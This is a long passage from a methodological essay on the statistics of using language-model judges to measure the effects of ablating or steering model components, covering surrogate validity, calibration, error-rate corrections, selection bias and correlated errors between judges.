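Replies with the same score should get the same spread of human ratings, whichever head the researcher ablated. The judge with the length bias fails this test. Suppose the unmodified model's answers are all 300 words long, and a score of 70 corresponds to a quality of 58. If ablating head A shortens the answers to 200 words, the same score corresponds to a quality of 62, and if ablating head B lengthens them to 350 words, it corresponds to 56.

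Prentice stresses that his definition of a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but not when comparing preventive drugs. A surrogate fails when a treatment affects the true outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

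In a component study, each intervention is a new treatment, and the judge's score must be a valid surrogate for behaviour under each one. Evidence that a judge agrees with people on ordinary replies doesn't establish that it measures the effect of ablating head A, and success with head A doesn't establish that it will work for head B. A check on one head is still reasonable evidence about the other if removing either simply makes replies shorter, but not if removing one shortens replies and removing the other makes them sarcastic.

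Prentice asked only for a qualitative link because a quantitative one would be much harder to apply. But researchers who rank components need to know how large each effect is. Fleming and DeMets come closer to this in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, where they require the effect on the surrogate to reliably predict the effect on the clinical outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a surrogate can predict patients' survival while changes in it due to treatment do not predict changes in survival. Besides its effect through the surrogate, a treatment may have a direct effect, such as a lethal side effect. Improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival if the side effect is independent of the surrogate, but if the side effect grows in step with the benefit, patients may gain nothing however much the surrogate improves. Steering could have the same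 problem if stronger steering makes replies both more candid and less accurate, and the judge scores only candour.

### Causal Judge Evaluation, step by step

Prentice's condition suggests a way to correct a judge's scores. If $P(Y \mid S)$ is the same for every intervention, a researcher can learn from a small labelled sample which rating to expect at each score, then apply that conversion to every intervention. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) do this for policies, their term for complete configurations of a model and a prompt, and test whether the conversion still holds for each one.

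They begin by collecting reference labels for a small random share of responses from one base policy. They fit a function $f$ that converts judge scores into expected labels, choosing the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(Y_i - f(S_i)\right)^2$$

among all functions that never decrease. This is isotonic regression. Suppose four responses have judge scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 and labels of 40, 55, 45 and 70. The middle two labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 40, 50, 50 and 70. The overall average stays at 52.5. The fit assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship except its direction, so it can handle a judge that bunches most of its scores between 70 and 90.

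A function of the score alone can't correct the problem in the two-head example. If ablating head A lowers every score, the converted scores can only fall or stay level, so removing the head will still tend to look harmful. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a two-stage version. They fit a smooth function of the score and the response's length, rank the responses by its value, and run isotonic regression on the ranks. With the judge in the example, the smooth function should deduct about 0.04 points per word. In their experiments, including length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in each policy's estimated value rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

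The correction for length comes from the base policy's responses, where answers may be long because the question was hard. An ablation can also lengthen answers by making the model ramble, and the right deduction for that extra length may be different. So the correction needs to be tested on the ablated model's responses.

The last step provides one. For a new policy $\pi'$, let $X$ stand for the covariates, such as length. Then

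$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y - f(S,X)].$$

The left side is the error in the policy's estimated value. The right side is the policy's mean residual, which the researcher can measure by labelling a sample of its responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the mean residual is consistent with zero, they reuse the conversion. If not, they either fit a new conversion with labels from that policy or report no absolute value for it.

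This test is weaker than Prentice's criterion because only the average has to be right. Overrated warm replies and underrated blunt ones could cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of the score to catch errors that cancel out overall.

### What the method achieved

Landesberg and Narayan tested five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The others were the same setup with a different random seed (the "clone"), the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels.

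The conversion passed the residual test for the clone, the modified prompt and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful policy, where the mean residual was −0.31. The converted scores for that policy's answers were on average 0.31 higher than the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the five policies, this one most resembles a model that an intervention has damaged, so a judge calibrated on normal text may give misleading scores on steered text.

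The nominal 95% confidence intervals that Landesberg and Narayan computed from raw judge scores contained the true value in 0 of 50 runs. These intervals account for sampling noise but not bias, so with thousands of prompts they narrow around the wrong value. When they calibrated the scores but treated the fitted conversion as exact, coverage was still only 15% to 52%, because a conversion fitted to a few dozen or a few hundred labels is itself uncertain. They reached about 95% by adding the average residual of the labelled responses to the estimate and refitting the conversion in each of 2,000 resampled datasets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found 0% coverage for raw intervals on win rates when the judge's bias was substantial.

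For a component study, though, the 0 of 50 result matters less than it seems to. It concerns the value of each policy on its own, so a constant bias can produce it, even though that bias would cancel in a comparison with the unmodified model. Ranking policies is closer to a component search, and the raw scores already ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores with length. Calibration helped the estimated values much more, cutting their error by 72%.

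Landesberg and Narayan also tested the cheaper approach of reweighting the base policy's responses to stand in for another policy's. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size rose above 80%, yet the method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Only 19% to 49% of the base policy's responses were typical of what the three policies other than the clone would write, so much of the relevant text was missing. Part of the failure may come from unreliable token probabilities, which they obtained from a hosting service. Even for the clone, the effective sample size before smoothing was 26%, when it should have been close to 100%. Running the target model locally might reduce this problem, but it would not supply the missing text.

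The main weakness of the benchmark is that its reference labels came from GPT-5. It therefore shows that a few of GPT-5's scores can correct a cheaper model's scores, but not that the corrected scores match what people think. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both overrate long answers by the same amount, the mean residual is zero and the policy passes the residual test. GPT-5 also scored each response only once, with random sampling, so the labels are noisy. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the reference labels reflect what stakeholders value, and regard the choice of labels as a separate question. They do have some evidence from programming tasks where unit tests supplied objective labels. On these tasks, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% for policies that passed the residual test, provided at least 10% of responses had labels. GPT-4o-mini failed the test when it judged its own code.

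### Correcting a yes-or-no judge by its error rates

Many persona studies reduce each grade to a yes or a no, such as misaligned or not. For verdicts of this kind, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. People label a small set of responses to estimate both. If the judge flags a share $\hat p$ of all the responses, the corrected share is

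$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. On average, it overstates true shares below 75% and understates those above. If it flags 30% of responses, the corrected share is zero, because this judge would flag 30% even if there were no true cases.

They calculate that in this case about 200 labels give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, however many responses the judge scores. This example is favourable because the formula cuts the interval off at zero. If the judge flags half the responses, the corrected share is 33%, and the same formula gives an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels split evenly between true cases and others. Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by first labelling a small pilot sample and then collecting more labels of whichever type contributes more uncertainty.

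When we subtract the unmodified model's corrected share, $q_0 - 1$ cancels and only the division by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ remains. For the judge in the example, the correction divides every raw effect by 0.6. So if the error rates are the same for every intervention, the correction changes the size of the effects but not the ranking of components. Like calibration, it can't show whether an intervention has made the judge's errors more common.

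A judge's error rates and calibration become unreliable in different circumstances. For example, a judge might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the unmodified model, the only model for which the researcher has labels.

| Condition | Truly malicious | Flagged by the judge | Estimate by calibration | Estimate by error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 10% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
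| Steering makes more replies malicious | 50% | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Steering makes harmless replies theatrical, and the judge flags 20% of them instead of 10% | 10% | 27% | 14% | 21% |

In the unmodified model, half of the flagged replies are malicious, so calibration converts each flag into a 50% chance of malice. After the first kind of steering, 90% of the flagged replies are malicious, so the old conversion gives much too low an estimate. The error-rate correction gives the right estimate because the judge still flags 90% of malicious replies and only 10% of harmless ones. This judge fails Prentice's conditional test, since a flagged reply is more likely to be malicious after steering, but it satisfies his definition, since the flagged share changes only if the malicious share does. In the last row, the judge's specificity has dropped, and both methods show an increase in malice that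 hasn't happened.

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. Both achieved coverage of at least 95%, but the intervals were about ±1.5 points with calibration and ±13.5 with error rates. The error-rate method loses information by reducing each score to a yes or a no, and dividing by a small $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ magnifies any error in the estimated rates. But when they changed the share of positive labels in the labelled set to 30% or 70%, compared with 51% in the test set, calibration was off by 14 points, while the error-rate method had an average bias of less than 1 point.

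They consider matching sets to be the typical experimental design, but the sets rarely match in a search for components, because the researcher is looking for interventions that change how often the behaviour occurs. Calibrating on the unmodified model and then steering guarantees a mismatch whenever the steering works. If almost all of the unmodified model's replies score near zero for evil, there may also be no labelled replies to show what a score of 80 means, and isotonic regression gives higher scores the last value it fitted. The labelled set for either method should therefore include responses produced under the interventions.

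### Auditing a component study

The case for applying this audit to attention heads and latents is theoretical, because Landesberg and Narayan compared whole models and prompts and did not intervene on components. Their algebra holds for any change to the text, so a modified model can take the place of a policy. It is less certain that the audit is practical for hundreds of interventions with small effects.

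Human ratings of random samples from the unmodified and modified models can do more than test the judge. The researcher can use them to measure the change in its error and subtract it. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies to judges of search results. The judge scores a large set of responses, and a small set with human labels shows how far its scores are off. For a component, let $\hat e_c$ be the average of $S - Y$ over the labelled responses written under intervention $c$, and $\hat e_0$ the same average for the unmodified model. The corrected effect is

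$$\hat\Delta_c = \left(\bar S_c - \bar S_0\right) - \left(\hat e_c - \hat e_0\right).$$

With random samples from both conditions, this estimate is right on average in every row of the table above. In the last row, the flagged share and the judge's average error both rise by 9 points, so the estimated effect is zero. Scoring more responses with the judge reduces noise without adding bias. However, each intervention needs its own labels.

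The number of labels needed depends on how much the judge's error varies from one response to the next. If the error has standard deviation $s$, detecting a change of $\delta$ in the average error with 80% power takes about $2 \times 7.84\, s^2/\delta^2$ labels in each condition.

| Change in average error | Labels per condition, good judge ($s = 10$) | Labels per condition, poor judge ($s = 20$) |
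|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 63 |
| 4 points (head A) | 98 | 392 |
| 2 points (head B) | 392 | 1,568 |
| 1 point | 1,568 | 6,272 |

The 50 to 200 labels that Landesberg and Narayan suggest are more than enough to detect an error of 31 points. With a good judge, they would be enough to reliably detect a change of about 3 to 6 points, which is sufficient for head A but not for head B. Using the same prompts in both conditions should help, because any error that depends only on the prompt then cancels.

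Labelling every component is infeasible in most studies. At 98 labels per head, a model with 368 heads would need about 36,000 labels. The obvious choice is to label only the unmodified model and the shortlist, with each component at the strength the paper reports.

Labelling only the shortlist would expose the problem with head A but miss head B, whose small change in score kept it off the list. So some labels should go to components that the judge ranked low. Some of these can be chosen without labels, by measuring how much each intervention changes the length, formatting or tone of the replies. Length alone would have drawn attention to both heads. The rest should be chosen at random. With ten shortlisted heads, ten random ones and the unmodified model, 200 labels per condition comes to 4,200. The random heads provide some reassurance that the study would otherwise lack, but it is weak.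 Even if the judge's error holds steady for all ten, up to about a quarter of the unlabelled heads could still have the problem, at 95% confidence.

Twenty labelled interventions also allow a direct check of the requirement that Fleming and DeMets set out. The researcher can plot each intervention's effect on the human ratings against its effect on the judge's score and see whether the effect on the score predicts the effect on the ratings. Medical researchers can rarely do this well because each point requires an entire trial, whereas an interpretability researcher can add a point by ablating another head. The result would still be rough, since a correlation of 0.8 over 20 interventions has a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.92, and noise in the labels pulls the estimate down.

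A test that finds no change in the judge's error is weak evidence if the sample was too small to detect one. "No significant change in the judge's error" may describe a change of 0 ± 1 points or of 3 ± 5. Reporting the interval for $\hat e_c - \hat e_0$ beside each effect would be more informative, because readers could see whether the change in error could account for the effect. It would also avoid a problem with the Bonferroni correction, which Landesberg and Narayan use to limit false alarms across multiple tests. The correction makes each test less likely to detect a real change in error, and in an audit of 20 heads, missing a real change is a worse mistake than a false alarm.

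When the test fails, the researcher can still publish the corrected effect with its wider interval. In the two-head example, 200 labels per condition from a good judge would on average give 0 ± 2 points for head A and −3 ± 2 for head B, just enough to rank them correctly. The researcher can also fit a new conversion using labels from that intervention and check it on further labels. If there is no money for more labels, the researcher should report only the change in the judge's score, as in "ablating head A lowers the judge's score by 4 points", and make no claim about quality.

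Keeping the ranking while withdrawing the absolute values is harder to justify for components than for whole policies. Landesberg and Narayan could still rank the unhelpful policy last because the gap to the others was so large. Neighbouring components often differ by only a point or two, so an error big enough to fail the test is usually big enough to reorder them.

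## Circular validation: choosing and confirming with the same judge

Human labels are expensive, so many studies confirm a finding by running the judge again. The confirmation is circular if it repeats the errors that produced the finding. For example, a researcher might pick the latent that a judge scores highest for malice, then cite another high score from the same judge as evidence that the latent causes malice. The circularity is harder to spot when the judge also chose the texts that define a steering direction, when a second judge shares the first one's errors, or when the judge and the target model learned from the same data.

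### Picking the best of a thousand

Imagine a search through 1,000 components, none of which affects the behaviour. Random noise gives each estimated effect a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what 600 responses per component would produce if the judge flags 40% of them. The estimates average zero, but the researcher reports the highest one. With $m$ components and independent, normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$, its expected value is

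$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_c \hat\Delta_c\right] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, m\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{m-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. For 1,000 components the integral is 3.24, so the best one will look about 6.5 points strong.

| Components tested, none with an effect | Expected effect of the best one (noise of 2 points) | p-value if it were the only one tested |
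|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 0.12 |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 0.02 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 0.001 |

Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of 1,000 estimates will be about 7.2 points, but that component's true effect will average about 1.4 points.

Generating new responses for both the winner and the unmodified model removes the luck from the estimate, so its expected value is the true effect. But retesting ten finalists and reporting the best of them can add back up to 3.1 points of luck. If the claim is about prompts in general, the researcher also needs new prompts, because the winning component may happen to suit the old ones.

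*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) acknowledges a leak of this kind. Four of the eight Tiananmen prompts the researchers used to choose a steering strength for Qwen3-8B were also in the test set. They also say they have not checked their top steering score, 5.0 out of 5, against human labels.

Searching over layers and strengths has the same effect as searching over components. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 trials to find the best layer and strength for each steering vector. A judge scores every trial, and the best score becomes the measure of steering quality. If all 50 settings were equally good and each score had 2 points of noise, that measure would be 4.5 points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller because many settings are clearly bad, and much of it should cancel in comparisons between concepts that each had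 50 trials. It would matter more if someone quoted the best score as the vector's expected performance.

Fresh samples don't remove a judge's stylistic bias, which favours some components over others. Suppose this bias, like the noise, has a standard deviation of 2 points across the 1,000 ineffective components. The top-scoring component will then appear to have an effect of about 9.2 points, which will drop to about 4.6 on fresh samples. A reader would think the effect had shrunk but replicated, although the component has no effect.

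*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example of a judge error that would recur on fresh samples. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B towards corrigibility (willingness to let people change it) and asked whether it would accept a new conversational style. With strong steering, the model began "I'm ready to give it a go!" and then asked "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over. The judge still rated this response as corrigible. The researchers filter on fluency to deal with this, but a filter only helps with errors someone has already noticed.

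To expose other errors, researchers need a measure that doesn't share them. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed directions related to empathy from a model's activations and scored the responses with both a judge and a classifier. The judge's score fell, but most of the fall came from changes in response length. The classifier's score still fell after controlling for length. The classifier therefore exposed a bias in the judge and provided better evidence for the effect.

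*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a judge's verdicts on the target model's free generations separately from the model's preference between two fixed responses, one misaligned and one aligned. The judge's errors can't affect this preference, but the paper notes that the preference doesn't directly estimate how often the model generates misaligned text.

### Choosing the texts that define a direction

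A judge can influence a result before anyone steers the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter texts written under contrasting prompts, then computed persona vectors from the texts that remained. If the same judge then grades the steered text, its bias affects both the vector and the score.

A simple model shows by how much. Let $Q$ be the trait and $T$ an irrelevant style such as theatricality, independent of each other and each with a standard deviation of 1 across the candidate texts. The judge's score is $S = Q + bT$. If the judge sorts the texts into two groups that differ by $D$ in the trait, they will on average also differ by $bD$ in the style. Steering that reproduces both differences then changes the judge's score by

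$$D + b \cdot bD = (1 + b^2)\,D.$$

The style's share of this change is $b^2/(1+b^2)$, which equals $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's score and the trait. With $b = 0.5$, the judge's score correlates well with the trait ($r = 0.89$), but 20% of the apparent effect comes from style. With $b = 1$, $r$ is 0.71 and half of the effect comes from style. If the researcher had sorted the texts by the trait itself, the direction would contain no style and the judge would measure its effect correctly.

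This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all of the judge's error comes from a style that the target model can reproduce. Random errors would not shift the average activations in a consistent direction. Also, the contrasting prompts usually create most of the difference between the two sets of texts, and the judge only discards responses in which the model ignored the prompt. If it discards few, it adds little bias. But the prompts can also introduce the style, since a model told to be evil may well write like a stage villain. A judge that mistakes theatricality for evil would then approve both these texts and the steered responses.

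Testing the vector on new questions doesn't remove this circularity, and neither does showing that the vector is stable. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) extracts vectors for occupational roles from responses that a judge graded from 0 to 3 for how strongly and naturally they express the role. The researchers check that repeated runs produce a similar vector, then inject it and test whether the model's answers express the role. Repeatability shows that the vector isn't just noise, but a vector that mixes a role with a style would be repeatable too.

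An easy test is to compute the direction again without the judge's filter. If the two directions are nearly parallel, the filter had little effect on the direction. If they aren't, the researcher can have people grade a sample of the texts the judge kept and rejected, or rewrite the contrasting texts so that they differ in the trait but not in style. Human ratings of the steered text would also show whether the trait increased, however the researcher obtained the direction.

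### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

A metric is reliable if repeated measurements, or different raters, give consistent results, and valid if it measures the right thing. Agreement between two judges is evidence of reliability, but it implies validity only if the judges don't make the same mistakes.

Take two judges that each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of items. If they err on the same 20%, they agree perfectly.

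| Where the errors fall | How often the judges agree | Kappa | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same items | 100% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Independently | 68% | 0.36 | 6% |
| Never on the same item | 60% | 0.20 | 0% |

The kappa values assume that both verdicts are equally common. Both judges are 80% accurate in every row, but the more often they agree, the less likely a shared verdict is to be correct. If both judges misclassify harmless but theatrical replies as malicious, a latent that makes a model theatrical will appear to make it malicious, whichever judge is used.

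Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) rely on agreement in this way in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*. They asked whether signals inside a model can show if steering has worked. One signal is the branching factor, roughly the number of words the model chooses from at each step. Another is how close the model's word probabilities are to those implied by the steering vector alone. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings, and had each model continue the words "I think" for 30 tokens. ChatGPT-4o-mini and Gemini-Flash-2.5 scored each continuation for the concept and for coherence, and the product of the two scores measured success.

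The first comparison of the judges covered 72 steering conditions. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between conditions rather than between raters, was 0.78. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that falls when some judges score consistently higher than others, was only 0.23. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same mean and spread raised alpha to 0.85.

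These figures provide less separate evidence than they seem to. Jafari and colleagues describe the intraclass correlation as a measure of absolute agreement, but 0.78 is the value their test statistic gives for the consistency version, which ignores any constant gap between judges. The gap was large, with Gemini's scores averaging 0.40 and ChatGPT's 0.22. Alpha on rescaled scores is almost the same quantity as the ordinary correlation, which was 0.84. So the judges ranked the conditions similarly but disagreed about how successful the steering was. A constant gap doesn't affect comparisons between interventions. For example, when Jafari and colleagues replaced ordinary vector addition with a rotation of the activations, the smaller model's scores with one type of vector rose by 0.06 under both judges.

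The judges' scores then served "as ground truth" for a regression model that predicted them from the internal signals and the steering strength, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.54 for Gemini's. This shows that information inside the model can predict part of the variation in the judges' scores, which could make it unnecessary to grade settings that are likely to fail. Some of this predictive power may come from the steering strength, since very weak steering does nothing and very strong steering ruins the text. A regression on strength alone would show how much the internal signals add.

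The result doesn't establish that the signals predict successful steering as people would see it. An $R^2$ of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between prediction and judge. If the judge in turn has a correlation of 0.77 with human consensus, the figure estimated earlier for AxBench's judge, the correlation between the prediction and the consensus could be anywhere in the range

$$0.69 \times 0.77 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.69^2)(1-0.77^2)},$$

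which runs from about 0.07 to 0.99. The low end would require the signals to pick up mostly what the judge gets wrong. That is unlikely, but it isn't absurd if both respond to the same change in style.

Jafari and colleagues did not use human annotators because they considered annotation infeasible at the scale of 2,304 experiments and the quality of such text ambiguous. They chose judges from different companies to reduce the risk of a shared bias, and they list noise in the judges' labels among the study's limitations. The scale is a good reason not to have people label everything, but a sample would have been manageable. Two hundred continuations of 30 tokens each come to about 4,500 words, which one person could read in less than an hour.

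### Judges from different companies make similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did any two accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%.

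Studies of judges find the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The shared errors were also skewed towards one verdict, with false claims of a contradiction making up about half of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong.

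A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli's nine judges had $\bar\rho = 0.39$ and so were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

More capable judges don't solve the problem, because their errors are still correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better response was known. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

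Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong and three judges erred independently on 5% of the items, each judge would appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but wrong labels matter much more for judges that make few errors of their own. The 0.56 figure may therefore overstate how often frontier judges are wrong together, though label errors at this rate would not explain all of the correlation.

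On the same benchmark, the correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07. A small judge could therefore provide a useful second opinion, but it is wrong much more often, so many disagreements would come from its own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. This avoids circular validation because the labels on those examples come from outside the panel.

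### When the judge and the target model are related

In OpenAI's search for persona features, GPT-4o graded text from steered and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. A judge that shares the target model's misconceptions may miss them. Kim and colleagues explain that this inflates scores on factual questions because the judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 target models. They calculated similarity from how often two models chose the same options on multiple-choice questions, correcting for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. The judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the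 smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65), so choosing a judge from outside the target's family is not enough to avoid this bias.

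Judges also favour models trained on their output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on responses written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. With evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The scores below are for students based on Mistral 7B, mostly with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers.

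| How the student is related to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between responses, and the student learned from its choices | 5.2% |

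The effect isn't universal, as leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Where leakage did occur, style seems to have been a large part of the cause. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' text, but a small classifier could identify which of three teachers a student had with 82.4% accuracy. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses in a neutral style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

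A judge's preference for a related model can distort a component study when the intervention changes the feature that the judge favours. If a model learned its tidy, reassuring tone from GPT-4o's responses, ablating a head that carries this tone could lower GPT-4o's scores for honesty or helpfulness without making the model less honest or helpful. The distortion could be worse when training and the component search use the same reward model, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, including ways of exploiting the reward model's errors. Components that exploit those errors would then rank highly in the search.

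Choosing a judge with no known connection to the target model reduces these risks, although companies often don't disclose their models' training data. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each judge-target pair on data with known answers.

### When one judge can do both jobs

Researchers can use the same judge to choose a result and to confirm it if people have already checked that judge on the relevant texts. Similarly, a nurse can use one thermometer to find out which patients have a fever and to confirm it an hour later, because someone has already compared the thermometer with a reliable standard. That comparison is needed to guard against bias, since a second reading with the same thermometer guards only against chance.

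The check can be small if the task is clear. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o sorted responses into three classes by whether they refused a request. The researchers labelled 250 random responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 248. That puts its error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, so its mistakes could hardly explain a 20-point change in the refusal rate on similar text. The study also used GPT-4o to score the effect of steering on open-ended responses, which the check doesn't cover.

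Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly discuss circularity in *PERSONA*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for ten personality traits and used GPT-4.1-mini's scores both to choose the layer and to report the results. Luck played little part in the choice, because they compared only five layers and the best averaged 71.4, while the next best averaged 56.9.

To test for bias in the judge, Feng and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat GPT-4.1-mini's grading. All three judges gave very similar scores, but they could still share the same errors. Three human experts also rated 200 responses without knowing the steering strength. For each of the ten traits, Feng and colleagues correlated GPT-4.1-mini's ratings with the experts' average, and the mean correlation was 0.91. This is much stronger evidence than agreement between judges, because it comes from people and covers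 text from all the steering strengths. However, the experts used a five-point scale and different questions from those used to choose the layer. The ratings for each trait were also averaged over all four strengths, so they don't show whether the judge and the experts agree on how much steering changed the trait.

How much that gap matters depends on the size of the effect. Steering towards nervousness raised the judge's score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, and a judge that tracks experts this well is very unlikely to produce a change that large through bias alone. Steering towards self-interest at the lower strength raised the score only from 7.7 to 12.6. The length-biased judge in the two-head example had a correlation of 0.93 with true quality and still got one head's effect wrong by 4 points, so a correlation of 0.91 can't rule out that most of this 4.9-point rise is bias.

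## Explaining the judge's preferences instead of the model's behaviour

Even a judge that agrees perfectly with people can lead a researcher to explain the judge instead of the model. A judge scores only the text, so a component of the target model can affect the score only by changing some feature of the text, such as its accuracy, warmth or length. The size of the effect depends partly on the target model, through how much the component changes that feature, and partly on the judge, through how much weight it gives the feature.

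### Three heads, two judges

Suppose a judge scores text by adding up its features, with weight $w_k$ on feature $k$. If intervening on component $c$ changes the average of feature $k$ by $d_{ck}$, the effect on the score is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_k w_k\, d_{ck}.$$

For real judges, the formula holds approximately for small changes if $w_k$ is the slope of the score with respect to feature $k$. That slope can vary with the text. For example, a joke may raise the score of a wedding speech but lower the score of a letter about taxes.

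In a hypothetical example, amplifying one attention head raises accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations, amplifying a second raises warmth by 0.5, and amplifying a third raises length by 0.8.

| Head | Change in its feature | Judge A's weight | Effect on A's score | Judge B's weight | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy head | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Warmth head | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
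| Length head | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |

Judge A ranks the accuracy head first and judge B ranks it last, although the target model is the same. Neither judge is wrong. A panel of accountants might weigh the features like judge A, and a panel of hotel guests might weigh them like judge B. Each judge would then agree perfectly with its own panel and pass any test that checks its scores against that panel's labels.

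Human labels can also reflect features that the researcher didn't have in mind. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted the labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the responses alone. They reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots.

Two judges can agree closely on ordinary replies and still disagree about components. Good replies tend to be accurate, warm and thorough all at once. If each pair of features has a correlation of 0.6 across ordinary replies, the scores of judges A and B have a correlation of 0.85. But an intervention can change one feature without the others. Across many heads whose effects on the three features are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the effects that the two judges measure is only

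$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 2 \times 8 + 1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+8^2+3^2}} \approx 0.43.$$

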